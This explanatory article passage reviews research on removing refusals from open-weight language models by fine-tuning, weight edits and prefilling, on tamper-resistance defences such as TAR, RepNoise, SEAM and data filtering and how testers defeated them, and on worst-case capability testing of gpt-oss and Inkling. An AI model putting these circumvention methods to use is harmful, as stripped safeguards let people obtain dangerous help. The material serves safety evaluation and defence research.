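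Larger models were no more resistant to attack in a preliminary test. Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93, while a related 8-billion-parameter model reached 0.83 under the same attack. Qwen3-32B reached 0.86, compared with 0.81 for Qwen3-8B. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* likewise reports that the gap between models with and without their safeguards often widens with size.

Most of the five hardened models were no more resistant to tampering than the ordinary versions. The best one had a worst-case score 0.12 lower than the ordinary version of the same model, but even before tampering it got only 18% on the general test, compared with about 45% for the ordinary version. Some of its answers were marked wrong only because of their format, but a more lenient grader still gave it only 24%.

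Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences to each of three models and attacked the 21 additional hardened models that resulted. None withstood the full set of attacks while keeping its ordinary abilities. They also adjusted two of the defences to resist a weaker attack that used fewer training steps and mostly harmless material. Adjusting one of these defences cut Qwen3-8B's score under the weaker attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Against full-strength fine-tuning, neither defence kept any model's score below 0.82.

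A defence that stops a weak attack could still help against accidental loss of refusals or a half-hearted attempt to remove them, but the results are discouraging for developers worried about determined attackers. Hossain concludes in the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* that current defences cannot guarantee that a released model stays safe once anyone can modify it.

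### Do better refusals survive tampering better?

If models that refuse harmful requests more reliably before tampering also did so afterwards, a good jailbreak score would be evidence of tamper resistance. The score would then matter to a release decision even if every serious attacker planned to change the weights.

The TamperBench results cannot settle whether this is so, because the models' scores after tampering were too close together to show much effect from their original refusals. Mistral-7B-Instruct started with a StrongREJECT score of 0.64, while its base version, which had not been trained for conversation, started at 0.31. After tampering, both scored between 0.86 and 0.90, as did the other ordinary models of their size.

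Other comparisons between base models and their finished versions gave conflicting results. Across the malicious attacks, the finished Qwen3-4B averaged 0.76 and its base version 0.84, so the extra training may have helped a little. Finished Llama 3 models, however, tended to be more harmful after tampering than their base versions. At 8 billion parameters, the two versions refused equally often, but the finished one gave slightly more specific and convincing answers. A difference in answer quality can therefore look like a difference in tamper resistance. The smallest models also scored lower mainly because their answers were worse.

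Cao and colleagues' study of harmless fine-tuning offers another way to look for a connection. The table gives the share of harmful requests each model complied with before fine-tuning, and the highest share among its fine-tuned versions. It includes only light fine-tuning, which they applied to all eight models.

| Model | Complied before | Highest compliance after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7% | 59.0% |
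| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.7% | 21.9% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 1.0% | 47.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.4% | 35.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.1% | 21.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.1% | 33.7% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 7.3% | 23.6% |
| Ministral-8B | 24.3% | 91.7% |

The rank correlation between the two columns is about 0.13 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match), though eight models are too few to draw a firm conclusion. Ministral-8B was the worst both before and after, as expected if models with stronger refusals keep them, but Llama-3.1-8B started out safer than Gemma-3-12B and ended up much less safe. The requests also contained no jailbreaks, and deliberate tampering might give a different pattern. A modest connection could still exist, but developers don't currently have good reason to treat a strong jailbreak score as a sign that a model's refusals will be hard to remove.

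### Where removal falls short

Some attempts to remove refusals fail. One of the edits Young tried on a newer Gemma model made it refuse more often. Arditi and colleagues' edit worked less well on Llama 2 when the model read its developer's standing safety instructions before each request. With those instructions, the edited 7-billion-parameter version gave harmful answers 22.6% of the time, and the 70-billion-parameter version 4.4% of the time. Without them, the rates were 79.9% and 62.9%. Such instructions protect an open model only weakly, because whoever runs it can leave them out.

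Removing refusals also doesn't give a model new abilities, so how dangerous the edited model is depends mostly on what it could already do. Young cites an experiment in which an edit raised unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47 but raised the model's score on a security task only from 0.46 to 0.50.

Hardware is also an obstacle for the largest models. Lermen and colleagues estimate that a model with 70 billion parameters needs 70 to 80 gigabytes of memory in one compressed form and at least 35 gigabytes in a smaller one. At the same ratios, a model with a trillion parameters would need roughly 1,000 or 500 gigabytes, far more than one GPU holds. Fine-tuning needs additional memory.

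Larger models are more expensive and technically harder to tamper with, but an attacker can still do it by renting several GPUs. The open-weight models in these experiments had at most 72 billion parameters, so the low cost of tampering with them may not apply to a model more than ten times as large. However, tampering required little training data, which suggests that it would still cost very little compared with building such a model.

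### Why one stripped copy is enough

The cost of removing refusals matters less once somebody shares the stripped model, because downloading it takes no more skill than downloading the original. If a defence raised the cost of removal from $200 to $20,000, most people could no longer afford it, but one person who could might still publish a copy for everyone else. The effort that matters is therefore that of the most able person willing to share, which may be far less than a typical misuser would need.

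Models with their refusals removed are already common. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) identified 11,598 of them on Hugging Face, with an average of 15,461 downloads each. With that many downloads, a $200 removal would cost just over one cent per download. The number of users is probably smaller than the number of downloads, because one person may download a model several times. Hugging Face had flagged only 16.5% of these models as breaking its content policy.

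10a Labs counted 3,471 original stripped models published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026, along with 8,164 compressed versions, or about 2.4 for each original. Compression makes a model small enough to run on consumer hardware. Only 24% of those who stripped models also published compressed copies. These counts are approximate because 10a Labs used an AI model to sort its search results and did not check the sorting against human judgements.

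Deleting the original does little to end the supply, because other people keep copies in different places. One account that had published 936 compressed versions later disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models, but 10a Labs found that copies remained elsewhere. After the automated software appeared in late 2025, the number of newly stripped models rose from about 89 to about 338 a month.

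The most widely copied models aren't necessarily the most dangerous. About 41% of the entries that 10a Labs found had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, which makes them easy to run on a laptop but much less capable than the largest open models. People who use a stripped copy of a very large model don't have to remove the refusals themselves, but they still need the hardware to run it.

Convenience seems to matter more than the number of models on offer. 10a Labs found 1,643 published applications that used or recommended stripped models, and classed a quarter of them as explicitly malicious. The number of new applications began to climb in mid-2025, months before the automated software appeared, as ready-to-run copies became easier to obtain. At least one company has commissioned a stripped model and sells access to it online, so its customers don't need to download a model, own a powerful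 computer or know how to remove refusals.

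## Safeguards designed to survive tampering

If refusals were hard to remove, the main argument against using jailbreak scores in release decisions would fail. To make tampering harder, some researchers train a finished model so that later fine-tuning doesn't undo its safeguards. Others keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data, which leaves an attacker little to recover. In the bookshop example, the first method would train the assistant to withhold the murderer's name even after a reader retrains it, and the second would leave the last chapter out of its training data.

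### Unlearning and its reversal

Refusal training leaves a model's knowledge in place, so researchers have also tried to remove knowledge from finished models, which they call unlearning. One widely used method, RMU, trains the model on text about a dangerous topic to push its internal state towards random numbers. It also trains the model on other text to keep its internal state on that text close to what it was.

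*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) tested RMU on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. The test used WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. The questions cover expert knowledge close to what a weapons maker would need, but are not hazardous themselves. Guessing gives a score of 25%.

The original model got 70.5% of the biosecurity questions right, and RMU reduced this to 31.2%. Fine-tuning attacks brought the average back up to 64.9%. Unlearning therefore gave little protection, though these figures don't show whether the knowledge had stayed in the weights or the model relearned it from the attackers' training text.

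### How TAR trains against a simulated attacker

Tamirisa and colleagues wanted a safeguard that would survive such attacks. Their method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), starts with ordinary unlearning or refusal training. It then repeats the following steps, 750 times in the biosecurity experiment:

1. Make a copy of the model and fine-tune the copy as an attacker would, for 64 training steps. This is the inner loop.
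2. Measure how far the attack succeeded on the copy.
3. Work out which small change to the weights would make the attack less successful, and which would preserve the model's ordinary abilities.
4. Apply both changes to the original model and discard the copy. This completes one round of the outer loop.

The method looks for the weights $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_{\theta}\;\lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mathcal{A}}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(a(\theta);D_{\text{TR}})\big]+\lambda_{\text{retain}}\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta;D_{\text{retain}}).$$

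The first term averages ($\mathbb{E}$) the loss $L_{\text{TR}}$ over a set $\mathcal{A}$ of simulated attacks. An attack $a$ drawn from this set changes the weights $\theta$ to $a(\theta)$. The loss is low when the attacked copy still does badly on $D_{\text{TR}}$, text on the restricted topic.

The second term preserves the model's ordinary abilities. $D_{\text{retain}}$ is harmless text, and $L_{\text{retain}}$ rises if the model gets worse at predicting that text or if its internal state drifts from what it was before this training. The weights $\lambda_{\text{TR}}$ and $\lambda_{\text{retain}}$ determine how much each term counts, and Tamirisa and colleagues set them to 4 and 1 for biosecurity.

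Calculating exactly how a change to the original weights alters the attacked copy 64 steps later would take a great deal of computing. As a shortcut, TAR calculates which change would improve the attacked copy and applies that change directly to the original.

The choice of $L_{\text{TR}}$ mattered a lot. When Tamirisa and colleagues rewarded the model for making the attacker's prediction errors large, the model learned to make those errors rise sharply in the first few steps, and the attacker soon recovered. Rewarding uncertainty, so that the attacked copy assigned probability evenly across possible next words, worked better, and the simulated attacker failed throughout its run.

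The table compares biosecurity results. The third column shows the average result over 26 fine-tuning attacks, and the last column shows accuracy on unrelated subjects before any attack.

| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Biosecurity, before attacks | Biosecurity, after attacks | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 70.5% | 70.5% | 67.3% |
| RMU | 31.2% | 64.9% | 65.8% |
| TAR | 28.1% | 35.2% | 54.7% |

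TAR looked far more durable than RMU, but across biology, chemistry and computer security, it lowered accuracy on other subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points, a loss few developers would accept. It was also much less effective at preserving refusals than at keeping hazardous knowledge suppressed. After tampering, a version trained to keep refusing still complied with 63.9% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model.

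### Small changes that overturn claims of durability

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) repeated the attacks on the published TAR model. They also tested RepNoise, an earlier defence that pushes a model's internal state towards noise when it processes harmful requests. They mostly used attacks that each defence's inventors claimed it could withstand, but changed small details of the tests.

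Fine-tuning software usually shuffles the training examples, so two runs of the same attack can turn out differently. Tamirisa and colleagues reported that two of their attacks on TAR failed completely and that a third partly succeeded. Qi and colleagues ran each of these three attacks five times. The reported results fell within the range of the new runs, but each attack brought biosecurity accuracy above 60% at least once, so an attacker could get past the defence by trying again a few times.

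Other small changes had similar effects. Attacks succeeded more consistently when Qi and colleagues replaced the original study's training program with a standard one, and more consistently still when they slightly changed the training schedule. TAR seems to have worked largely by making the attacker's first few training steps go badly wrong, a weakness its inventors had tried to design out. Starting the training more gently avoided this problem.

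The question format also affected scores. An early version of the TAR model scored about 25% on bare multiple-choice biosecurity questions. When Qi and colleagues put the same questions in the model's normal chat format and read its full answers, it scored more than 45% without any tampering. A later version fixed this but was too cautious about harmless biology.

Qi and colleagues also tested whether unlearning had removed the knowledge. If it had, fine-tuning on text that doesn't contain the knowledge shouldn't bring it back. They fine-tuned the TAR model on harmless biology text, the material TAR was meant to preserve, and the model's biosecurity accuracy largely recovered. Fine-tuning the RepNoise model on just 100 harmless examples made it answer many harmful requests again. In both cases, the safeguard had made the ability harder to reach without removing it.

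Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), who invented RepNoise, had acknowledged part of the problem in *Representation Noising*. Their results depended heavily on the random numbers used in training. The defence survived three passes through the attacker's data with one set of random numbers, but the same kind of attack defeated it in one pass with another set.

Even so, results from a single run can be misleading. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) compares RepNoise with a newer defence, BECON, over three runs of one attack, using a harmfulness score where lower is better. RepNoise scored about 16, 44 and 37, while BECON scored 27, 25 and 25. Anyone who saw only the first run would have picked RepNoise, which did worse in the other two.

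Averages are a poor guide because, as with repeated jailbreak attempts, an attacker needs only one success. If a defence has an 80% chance of stopping each fine-tuning run, independently of the others, it will probably fail within five tries. The original report on TAR averaged results over 28 attacks, but Qi and colleagues point out that 20 of these were the same kind of fine-tuning on the same data with different settings. In the inventors' own tests, one attack broke most of the safeguard by training only a small add-on, as Lermen and colleagues had done with Llama 2.

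According to Casper and colleagues, papers on new defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, while outside tests support resistance to only several hundred training steps. A single step often processes dozens of examples, so the gap may be smaller than it looks. The claims about TAR are easier to compare because both are in steps. According to Qi and colleagues, its inventors first claimed resistance to 5,000 steps but claim only hundreds in the revised paper. Casper and colleagues add that defences that withstand more training tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

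### Attacks that need no training

TAR's inventors considered only attackers who fine-tune the model, and deliberately left out jailbreaks. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (May 2026), Kuo, Smith and Yadav tested attacks that involve no fine-tuning. They hardened several small models with either TAR or SEAM, a 2025 defence meant to make harmful fine-tuning backfire.

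Fine-tuning repeatedly nudges a model's weights in the direction that most reduces its errors on the training examples. Let $g_h$ be that direction for harmful examples and $g_b$ the direction for harmless ones. SEAM trains the model to reduce

$$\cos(g_h,g_b)=\frac{g_h\cdot g_b}{\lVert g_h\rVert\,\lVert g_b\rVert},$$

which is 1 when the two directions are the same and −1 when they are opposite. If they are close to opposite, each step that makes the model better at harmful tasks makes it worse at everything else. An attacker who fine-tunes it should end up with a model that is useless.

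Kuo and colleagues tried two attacks that don't trigger this mechanism because they involve no fine-tuning. The first edits the model to suppress the refusal direction, based on the finding by Arditi and colleagues. The second, called prefilling, supplies the opening words of a compliant answer and lets the model continue. Kuo and colleagues reported success rates from 16% to 96% against the hardened models, depending on the defence, the model and the requests.

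SEAM gave very little protection against the edit. On HarmBench requests, a version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct hardened with SEAM complied 1% of the time before the edit and 93% afterwards, compared with 97% for an edited model with no added defence. TAR did better on the same model, but the edit still raised the TAR version's compliance from 5% to 26% on a second set of requests and from 4% to 62% on a third.

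For these figures, Kuo and colleagues tried 96 versions of the edit and counted a request as answered if any of the 96 edited models complied, which favors the attacker. With a single version, chosen by testing on other requests, the SEAM model complied with 58% and 84% of requests on two of the three sets but only 8% on HarmBench. With five versions, it complied with 90% on HarmBench, so the attack didn't need all 96.

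TAR's apparent advantage is also uncertain. The hardened model scored 47.4% on a general-knowledge test, compared with 68.0% for the original, and it complied with 29% of HarmBench requests before any attack. In a separate comparison of defences, Kuo and colleagues found that the edit succeeded against TAR 83% of the time, compared with 26% on the same requests in the first experiment. This comparison included their own defence, abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which trains a model against simulated edits.

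| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Success of fine-tuning | Success of editing |
|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 76.6% | 99% |
| SEAM | 73.4% | 98% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83% |
| ART | 76.8% | 65% |
| TAR and ART together | 43.0% | 67% |

ART helped against the edit but did nothing against fine-tuning. TAR did most against fine-tuning, the attack it was trained on. SEAM barely helped against either, though Kuo and colleagues trained it on the data used for TAR rather than on SEAM's own data, which may have weakened it. Even TAR and ART combined failed against the edit about two-thirds of the time.

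An attacker will choose whichever method is cheapest. If $c_r$ is the cost of getting past a model's safeguards by method $r$, then the protection they provide is worth only

$$C=\min_r c_r.$$

If a free jailbreak prompt has the same effect as fine-tuning, making fine-tuning more expensive leaves $C$ near zero. A model that resists fine-tuning but not jailbreaks therefore has little protection, and developers need to test its resistance to both together.

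The May 2026 study supports this only in part, because its more successful attack edited the weights, which is a form of tampering. Prefilling, which doesn't change the weights, raised compliance by at most 9 percentage points on the largest hardened models. It raised compliance more on smaller ones, especially when combined with the weight edit. On a SEAM model with 3 billion parameters, the edit alone succeeded 41% of the time, and the two attacks combined succeeded 80% of the time.

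*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* gives further evidence that prompts matter. It reports tests on three small open-weight models, including one with a self-destructive safeguard and one whose developers had built safety into its original training. Harmful responses rose substantially when the testers combined malicious standing instructions with prefilling, and also when they suppressed refusal inside the models. The study recommends testing prompts, internal signals and weights before release.

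### Keeping the knowledge out of the training data

A jailbreak can make a model answer questions it would otherwise refuse, but it can't supply facts the model never learned. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how much this protects an open-weight model. They work mainly at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and the UK AI Security Institute. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove text related to biological weapons.

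Closely analyzing hundreds of millions of documents would have taken too much computing, so the researchers filtered them in two stages. A program first searched each document for terms from a list drawn from specialist papers. More than 90% of documents contained too few of these terms to need further checks. A small AI model then classified the rest by whether they were really about the dangerous topics. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model. A stricter version skipped the second stage and removed every document flagged by the word search, about 8% of the main training data.

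O'Brien and colleagues also had to fix the test. They found that always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the WMDP biology questions, far above the 25% expected from guessing. They removed questions that other models could answer from the answer options alone, and added a version in which the model couldn't compare the options.

The filtered models did much worse than the ordinary one on these biology tests, but about as well on tests of general knowledge, reading and common sense. O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned them for 10,000 training steps on 305 million tokens (words or parts of words) of scientific text related to biological threats. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning for more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training.

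The filtered models also passed the check that TAR and RepNoise had failed. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them on unrelated encyclopedia articles, the models' knowledge of biological threats didn't improve. The same training quickly undid circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of harmful material. Filtering should therefore also survive the kind of harmless fine-tuning that often weakens refusals.

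O'Brien and colleagues also rewrote the specialist papers to contain errors and mixed them into the training data, expecting this to make the model still harder to retrain. They found no convincing improvement, and the false papers often raised the filtered models' test scores, perhaps by making the models more familiar with the vocabulary.

A more basic weakness of filtering is that users can supply the missing information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and gave the models a passage containing each answer. The filtered models did well, much like the unfiltered model. Circuit breaking stopped models from using the passages, but no defence or combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

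How much this weakness matters is unclear. O'Brien and colleagues note that someone who can find the right passage may not need a model. However, a model with a search tool could find and combine many passages itself. Human experts search their own field better than novices do, and Casper and colleagues suspect that models also search better in fields they know. If so, filtering would still help, but they knew of no direct test of this on large models.

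Filtering also changes what a jailbreak score means. A model that lacks the filtered-out knowledge may still try to answer a dangerous question and get it wrong, and HarmBench would count that answer as a successful attack. Grading answers for usefulness therefore matters even more for filtered models.

### Does filtering work on larger models?

It is still unclear whether filtering would protect a model as capable as the leading open-weight models. Three later studies extended *Deep Ignorance*, but the two on language models used smaller models. Those two tried to suppress medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge, because models that small can't do anything dangerous.

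Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and phrases from training data instead of whole documents. This loses less useful text, because a dangerous sentence often appears on an otherwise harmless page. An unfiltered model could match their largest filtered model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, at predicting medical text with about one seven-thousandth of the training computation. Removing whole documents was less effective, and an unfiltered model needed about one-thirtieth of the computation to match the result. Both methods had a greater effect on larger models.

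Resistance to fine-tuning improved by much less. Restoring the filtered model's performance took an attacker 13 times as much medical text as reversing RMU, but only 1.5 times as much when the researchers had removed whole documents. Larger models also needed less fine-tuning relative to the computation used to build them.

Rathi and Radford also tested whether a model can be trained to refuse questions about a subject that was filtered out of its training data. After refusal training, the model whose data had been filtered word by word refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing many harmless requests. The model whose data had been filtered document by document refused harmless requests almost as often as medical ones. Filtering and refusal training can therefore work together, but this depends on how the developer filters.

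*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, November 2026) went further by training against the unwanted knowledge from the start. Glarou and Jaggi removed medical documents from the training data and, every 50 training steps, adjusted the model to predict some of those documents less well. The resulting 1.03-billion-parameter model needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to catch up with a model trained on unfiltered data, compared with 0.10 million for a model protected by filtering alone.

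That is a twenty-fold improvement, but 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the text used to train the model, and fine-tuning on it would be very cheap. When Glarou and Jaggi increased the model's size from 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters, the amount of text needed to undo filtering alone fell slightly, from 0.13 to 0.10 million tokens, while the amount needed to undo their own method rose from 0.39 to 2.09 million.

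Filtering withstood 305 million tokens in O'Brien and colleagues' study but gave way after 0.10 million in Glarou and Jaggi's, probably mainly because the studies measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi stopped counting when a model predicted the words of medical papers as well as an unfiltered model did, and a model can learn to do much of that from the papers' style and vocabulary. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model could answer specialist questions, which takes more knowledge. The models, filters and subjects also differed, so the figures can't be put on one scale. A developer who reports only the number of tokens withstood leaves out what the attacker was trying to recover.

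Evidence from a large released model is less encouraging. Casper and colleagues cite a test in which one form of data filtering was ineffective for OpenAI's gpt-oss. They suspect that the filter's details matter a great deal, but developers seldom publish how much data they removed or how they removed it.

"Filtering" can also mean quite different things. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing personal data and sexual content from the training data, and leaves filters for individual harms to future work. That may be sensible, but it wouldn't stop a model from learning how to make a weapon.

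Developers of biology models already rely on filtering training data. The makers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that nobody had tested how well filtering survives tampering in such models. It sets out to measure how hard it is to restore the missing ability at different model sizes.

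Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works when a developer can remove a whole area of science or engineering, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity or a willingness to help with harmful requests. It is unclear whether filtering could limit hacking ability without also harming defensive security work, because the two draw on much the same knowledge. Filtering is therefore more promising against biological weapons than against the exploit-writing that worried Anthropic about GLM-5.3, and it offers little against fraud or harassment, which need no specialist knowledge.

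### What a convincing result would look like

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) argues that developers should open a model only when they have credible evidence that they can manage its risks. A tamper-resistance result could be part of that evidence, and would matter most for a model that is dangerous once its safeguards are removed.

Qi and colleagues suggest learning from the makers of safes. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes, which a buyer can compare with the burglars they expect. To rate a model similarly, testers would state which attacks they used, how much skill, data and computing they had, and which abilities they failed to restore.

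People who didn't design the defence should test it, because designers' own tests have repeatedly missed attacks that outsiders found easily. The testers should run each attack many times, vary the software and settings, and report the most successful run. They should also combine methods, including jailbreaks, edits, fine-tuning and supplying the missing information. They should test the model the developer intends to release, since results from a model with a few billion parameters may not hold for one a hundred times larger.

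The rating can justify a release only if the cheapest successful attack costs more than the most able person willing to share a stripped copy would spend. Even the best result so far doesn't show this. The longest attack in *Deep Ignorance* took about 17 hours on two data-centre GPUs. At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, that would cost about $100, half of what Lermen and colleagues budgeted to strip Llama 2. The filtered models withstood it, but this doesn't show whether they would withstand a $10,000 attack. Casper and colleagues raise the same concern, noting that thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, though suitable training text might be harder to get.

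A jailbreak score would be useful in such a rating. If a developer claims that a dangerous model is safe to release because its refusals survive tampering, a poor score is enough to refute the claim, since an attacker could bypass the refusals without tampering. A good score isn't enough to prove the claim, because an attacker might still succeed by tampering.

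## Testing a model's capabilities with its refusals removed

In a worst-case capability test, developers assume that someone has already removed the model's refusals. They make a copy that doesn't refuse, train it further for the harmful task, and measure how well it performs. The result doesn't depend on the jailbreak score, because the copy has no refusals to get past. In the bookshop example, the owner would retrain a copy of her assistant to talk freely, then see how much of the novel it could reveal.

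### How refusals distort a capability test

A model that refuses to answer a question gets no marks for it, even if it knows the answer. OpenAI gave gpt-oss-120b a set of long questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, on which human experts score about 20%. The version meant for release scored 0, which *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) attributes to its refusal to answer. A copy trained to comply scored higher than the experts.

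If a model refuses a share $r$ of the questions and gets a share $a$ of the others right, its score is

$$\text{score}=(1-r)\,a.$$

A score of 20% could come from a model that answers every question and gets 20% right ($r=0$, $a=0.2$), or from one that refuses three-quarters of the questions and gets 80% of the rest right ($r=0.75$, $a=0.8$). The second model would be far more dangerous once somebody removed its refusals.

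Not every capability test has this problem. Many use harmless questions that need similar skills. In OpenAI's hacking exercises, gpt-oss never refused. DeepSeek-V4-Pro occasionally refused the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) hacking tasks, but according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a few repeat attempts got past these refusals.

### The safety gap

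Researchers at FAR.AI call the difference between a model's dangerous capabilities with and without its safeguards the "safety gap". Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, estimate it from two measurements. One is a model's accuracy on the WMDP multiple-choice questions, and the other is how often it complies with openly dangerous requests. They multiply the two to get what they call effective dangerous capability, $E$, and then compare the original model with a stripped copy:

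$$E=\text{accuracy}\times\text{compliance},\qquad \text{gap}=E_{\text{stripped}}-E_{\text{original}}.$$

To keep refusals from affecting measured accuracy, the evaluators check which answer letter the model assigns the highest probability, even if it would have refused to answer.

Researchers tested five Llama 3 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. The original models typically complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests about biology, while the copies with refusals removed complied with up to 95%. Removing refusals barely changed accuracy, but accuracy rose with model size, from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest. If compliance rose from 5% to 95% in both of these models, the gap between the original and the modified copy, measured as compliance multiplied by accuracy, would be about 0.50 for the smallest and 0.77 for the largest.

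These figures probably understate the gap in knowledge between the smallest and largest models, because guessing alone gets 25% of the questions right. After a standard correction for guessing, the smallest model scores about 40% and the largest about 80%.

The original models' effective dangerous capability was roughly the same across sizes, except for one 70-billion-parameter model that complied unusually often. A developer who tested only the originals would have seen almost no sign that the larger models were more dangerous. Dombrowski and colleagues say such tests give misleading estimates of what malicious users could do with an open model.

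They found the same pattern in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, but two families are not enough to show that it holds generally. Their measure is also indirect. A model might do well on harmless multiple-choice questions and still give poor instructions for a weapon, in which case $E$ would be too high. Fine-tuning lowered the Llama models' scores on trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, though suppressing the refusal direction did not.

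For a release decision, $E_{\text{stripped}}$ matters more than the gap. The gap is zero for a model with no dangerous capabilities, but also for a very dangerous model that never refuses. Better refusal training lowers $E_{\text{original}}$ and so widens the gap, even if the stripped copy is no more dangerous than before.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI removed gpt-oss-120b's refusals and also trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, which they call malicious fine-tuning. They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise and a computing budget of millions of dollars but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch.

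Under OpenAI's safety policy, a model has "High" capability in biology if it can give novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. The study compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had already judged below High, and with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

For biology, Wallace and colleagues wanted the model to answer questions about creating threats, search the web well and find mistakes in laboratory procedures. The expert scores in the table come from their paper and from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

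| Biology test | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against experts | Against other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long questions on creating a threat | 20% | Better | Below o3, about level with the open models |
| Knowledge usually learned on the job | 80% | Worse | One point above o3, level with Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published lab procedures | 54% | Worse | Below o3, slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Errors in unpublished lab procedures | 36.4% | Worse | Below o3, clearly above the open models |

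SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests. On average the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing.

Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss for harm but not the other open models they compared it with, so they probably underestimated how dangerous those models could become. If they had fine-tuned all the models the same way, gpt-oss's lead would probably have been smaller.

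In cybersecurity, extra training meant to make the model better at breaking into computer systems had very little effect. On professional-level hacking puzzles, the fine-tuned model scored 3 points below o3, and its improvement over the original gpt-oss was within the margin of error. No model completed any of five simulated network attacks unaided, and the paper and the model card differ on whether any succeeded with hints. The model failed mostly because it managed its time badly, struggled with its tools and gave up on promising approaches too soon, not because it lacked hacking knowledge.

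Wallace and colleagues also estimated what a patient attacker could get by trying repeatedly. They fitted the puzzle results to

$$P(K)=1-(1-p)^{K^{\alpha}},$$

where $P(K)$ is the chance of solving a puzzle within $K$ tries and $p$ is the chance on one try. With $\alpha=1$ this is the formula for independent tries, and a smaller $\alpha$ means that later tries tend to fail in the same way as earlier ones. On this estimate, the model would need 367 tries to solve 75% of the professional puzzles. That might be practical for someone searching public code for vulnerabilities, but it would probably deter an attacker who is trying to go unnoticed on a live system.

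OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach the High level in biology or cybersecurity. The company published the weights on 5 August 2025, and Wallace and colleagues say their results contributed to that decision.

In the model card's jailbreak tests, the released gpt-oss-120b avoided unsafe answers about 98% to 99% of the time, roughly the same as OpenAI's closed model o4-mini. Further training then cut its refusal rate to nearly 0% without making it less capable. A jailbreak score of 50% would therefore not have changed the Advisory Group's finding about the fine-tuned model.

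OpenAI also asked outsiders to check its method. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, made 17 recommendations, but OpenAI limited METR to proposing changes possible within 14 business days. OpenAI counted 22 recommendations from all its reviewers and acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers marked as most urgent. The review led OpenAI to add a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

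### Thinking Machines' assessment of Inkling

In July 2026, the American company Thinking Machines Lab released the weights of Inkling, a model with 975 billion parameters that accepts text, images and audio. Because more capable models already existed, the company mainly wanted to know whether publishing the weights would add much to the risk from existing open models. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes three kinds of evidence.

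The first was a set of internal tests. Some measured the model's knowledge of hacking and of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and its ability to apply that knowledge in realistic settings. Others covered a wide range of misuse, including misuse by agents with tools. The rest paired harmful prompts with harmless ones that looked similar, in 17 languages and in text, images and audio. Inkling's results were similar to those of other open-weight models.

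Four outside organisations also tested the model before release. Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users, FAR.AI for dangerous capabilities in weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research for scheming and sabotage by the model itself.

Finally, the company fine-tuned Inkling to test its worst-case capabilities. It concluded that a release was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. It had also considered whether Inkling's handling of images and audio, or the ease of adapting it, might make a harmful ability easier to use, which a capability score alone might not reflect.

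The company published no scores from its dangerous-capability tests, so outsiders can't check the conclusion against the results. In his note *Inkling*, Willison (2026), a software developer who follows new models closely, says the model card is much shorter than he has come to expect from American AI companies.

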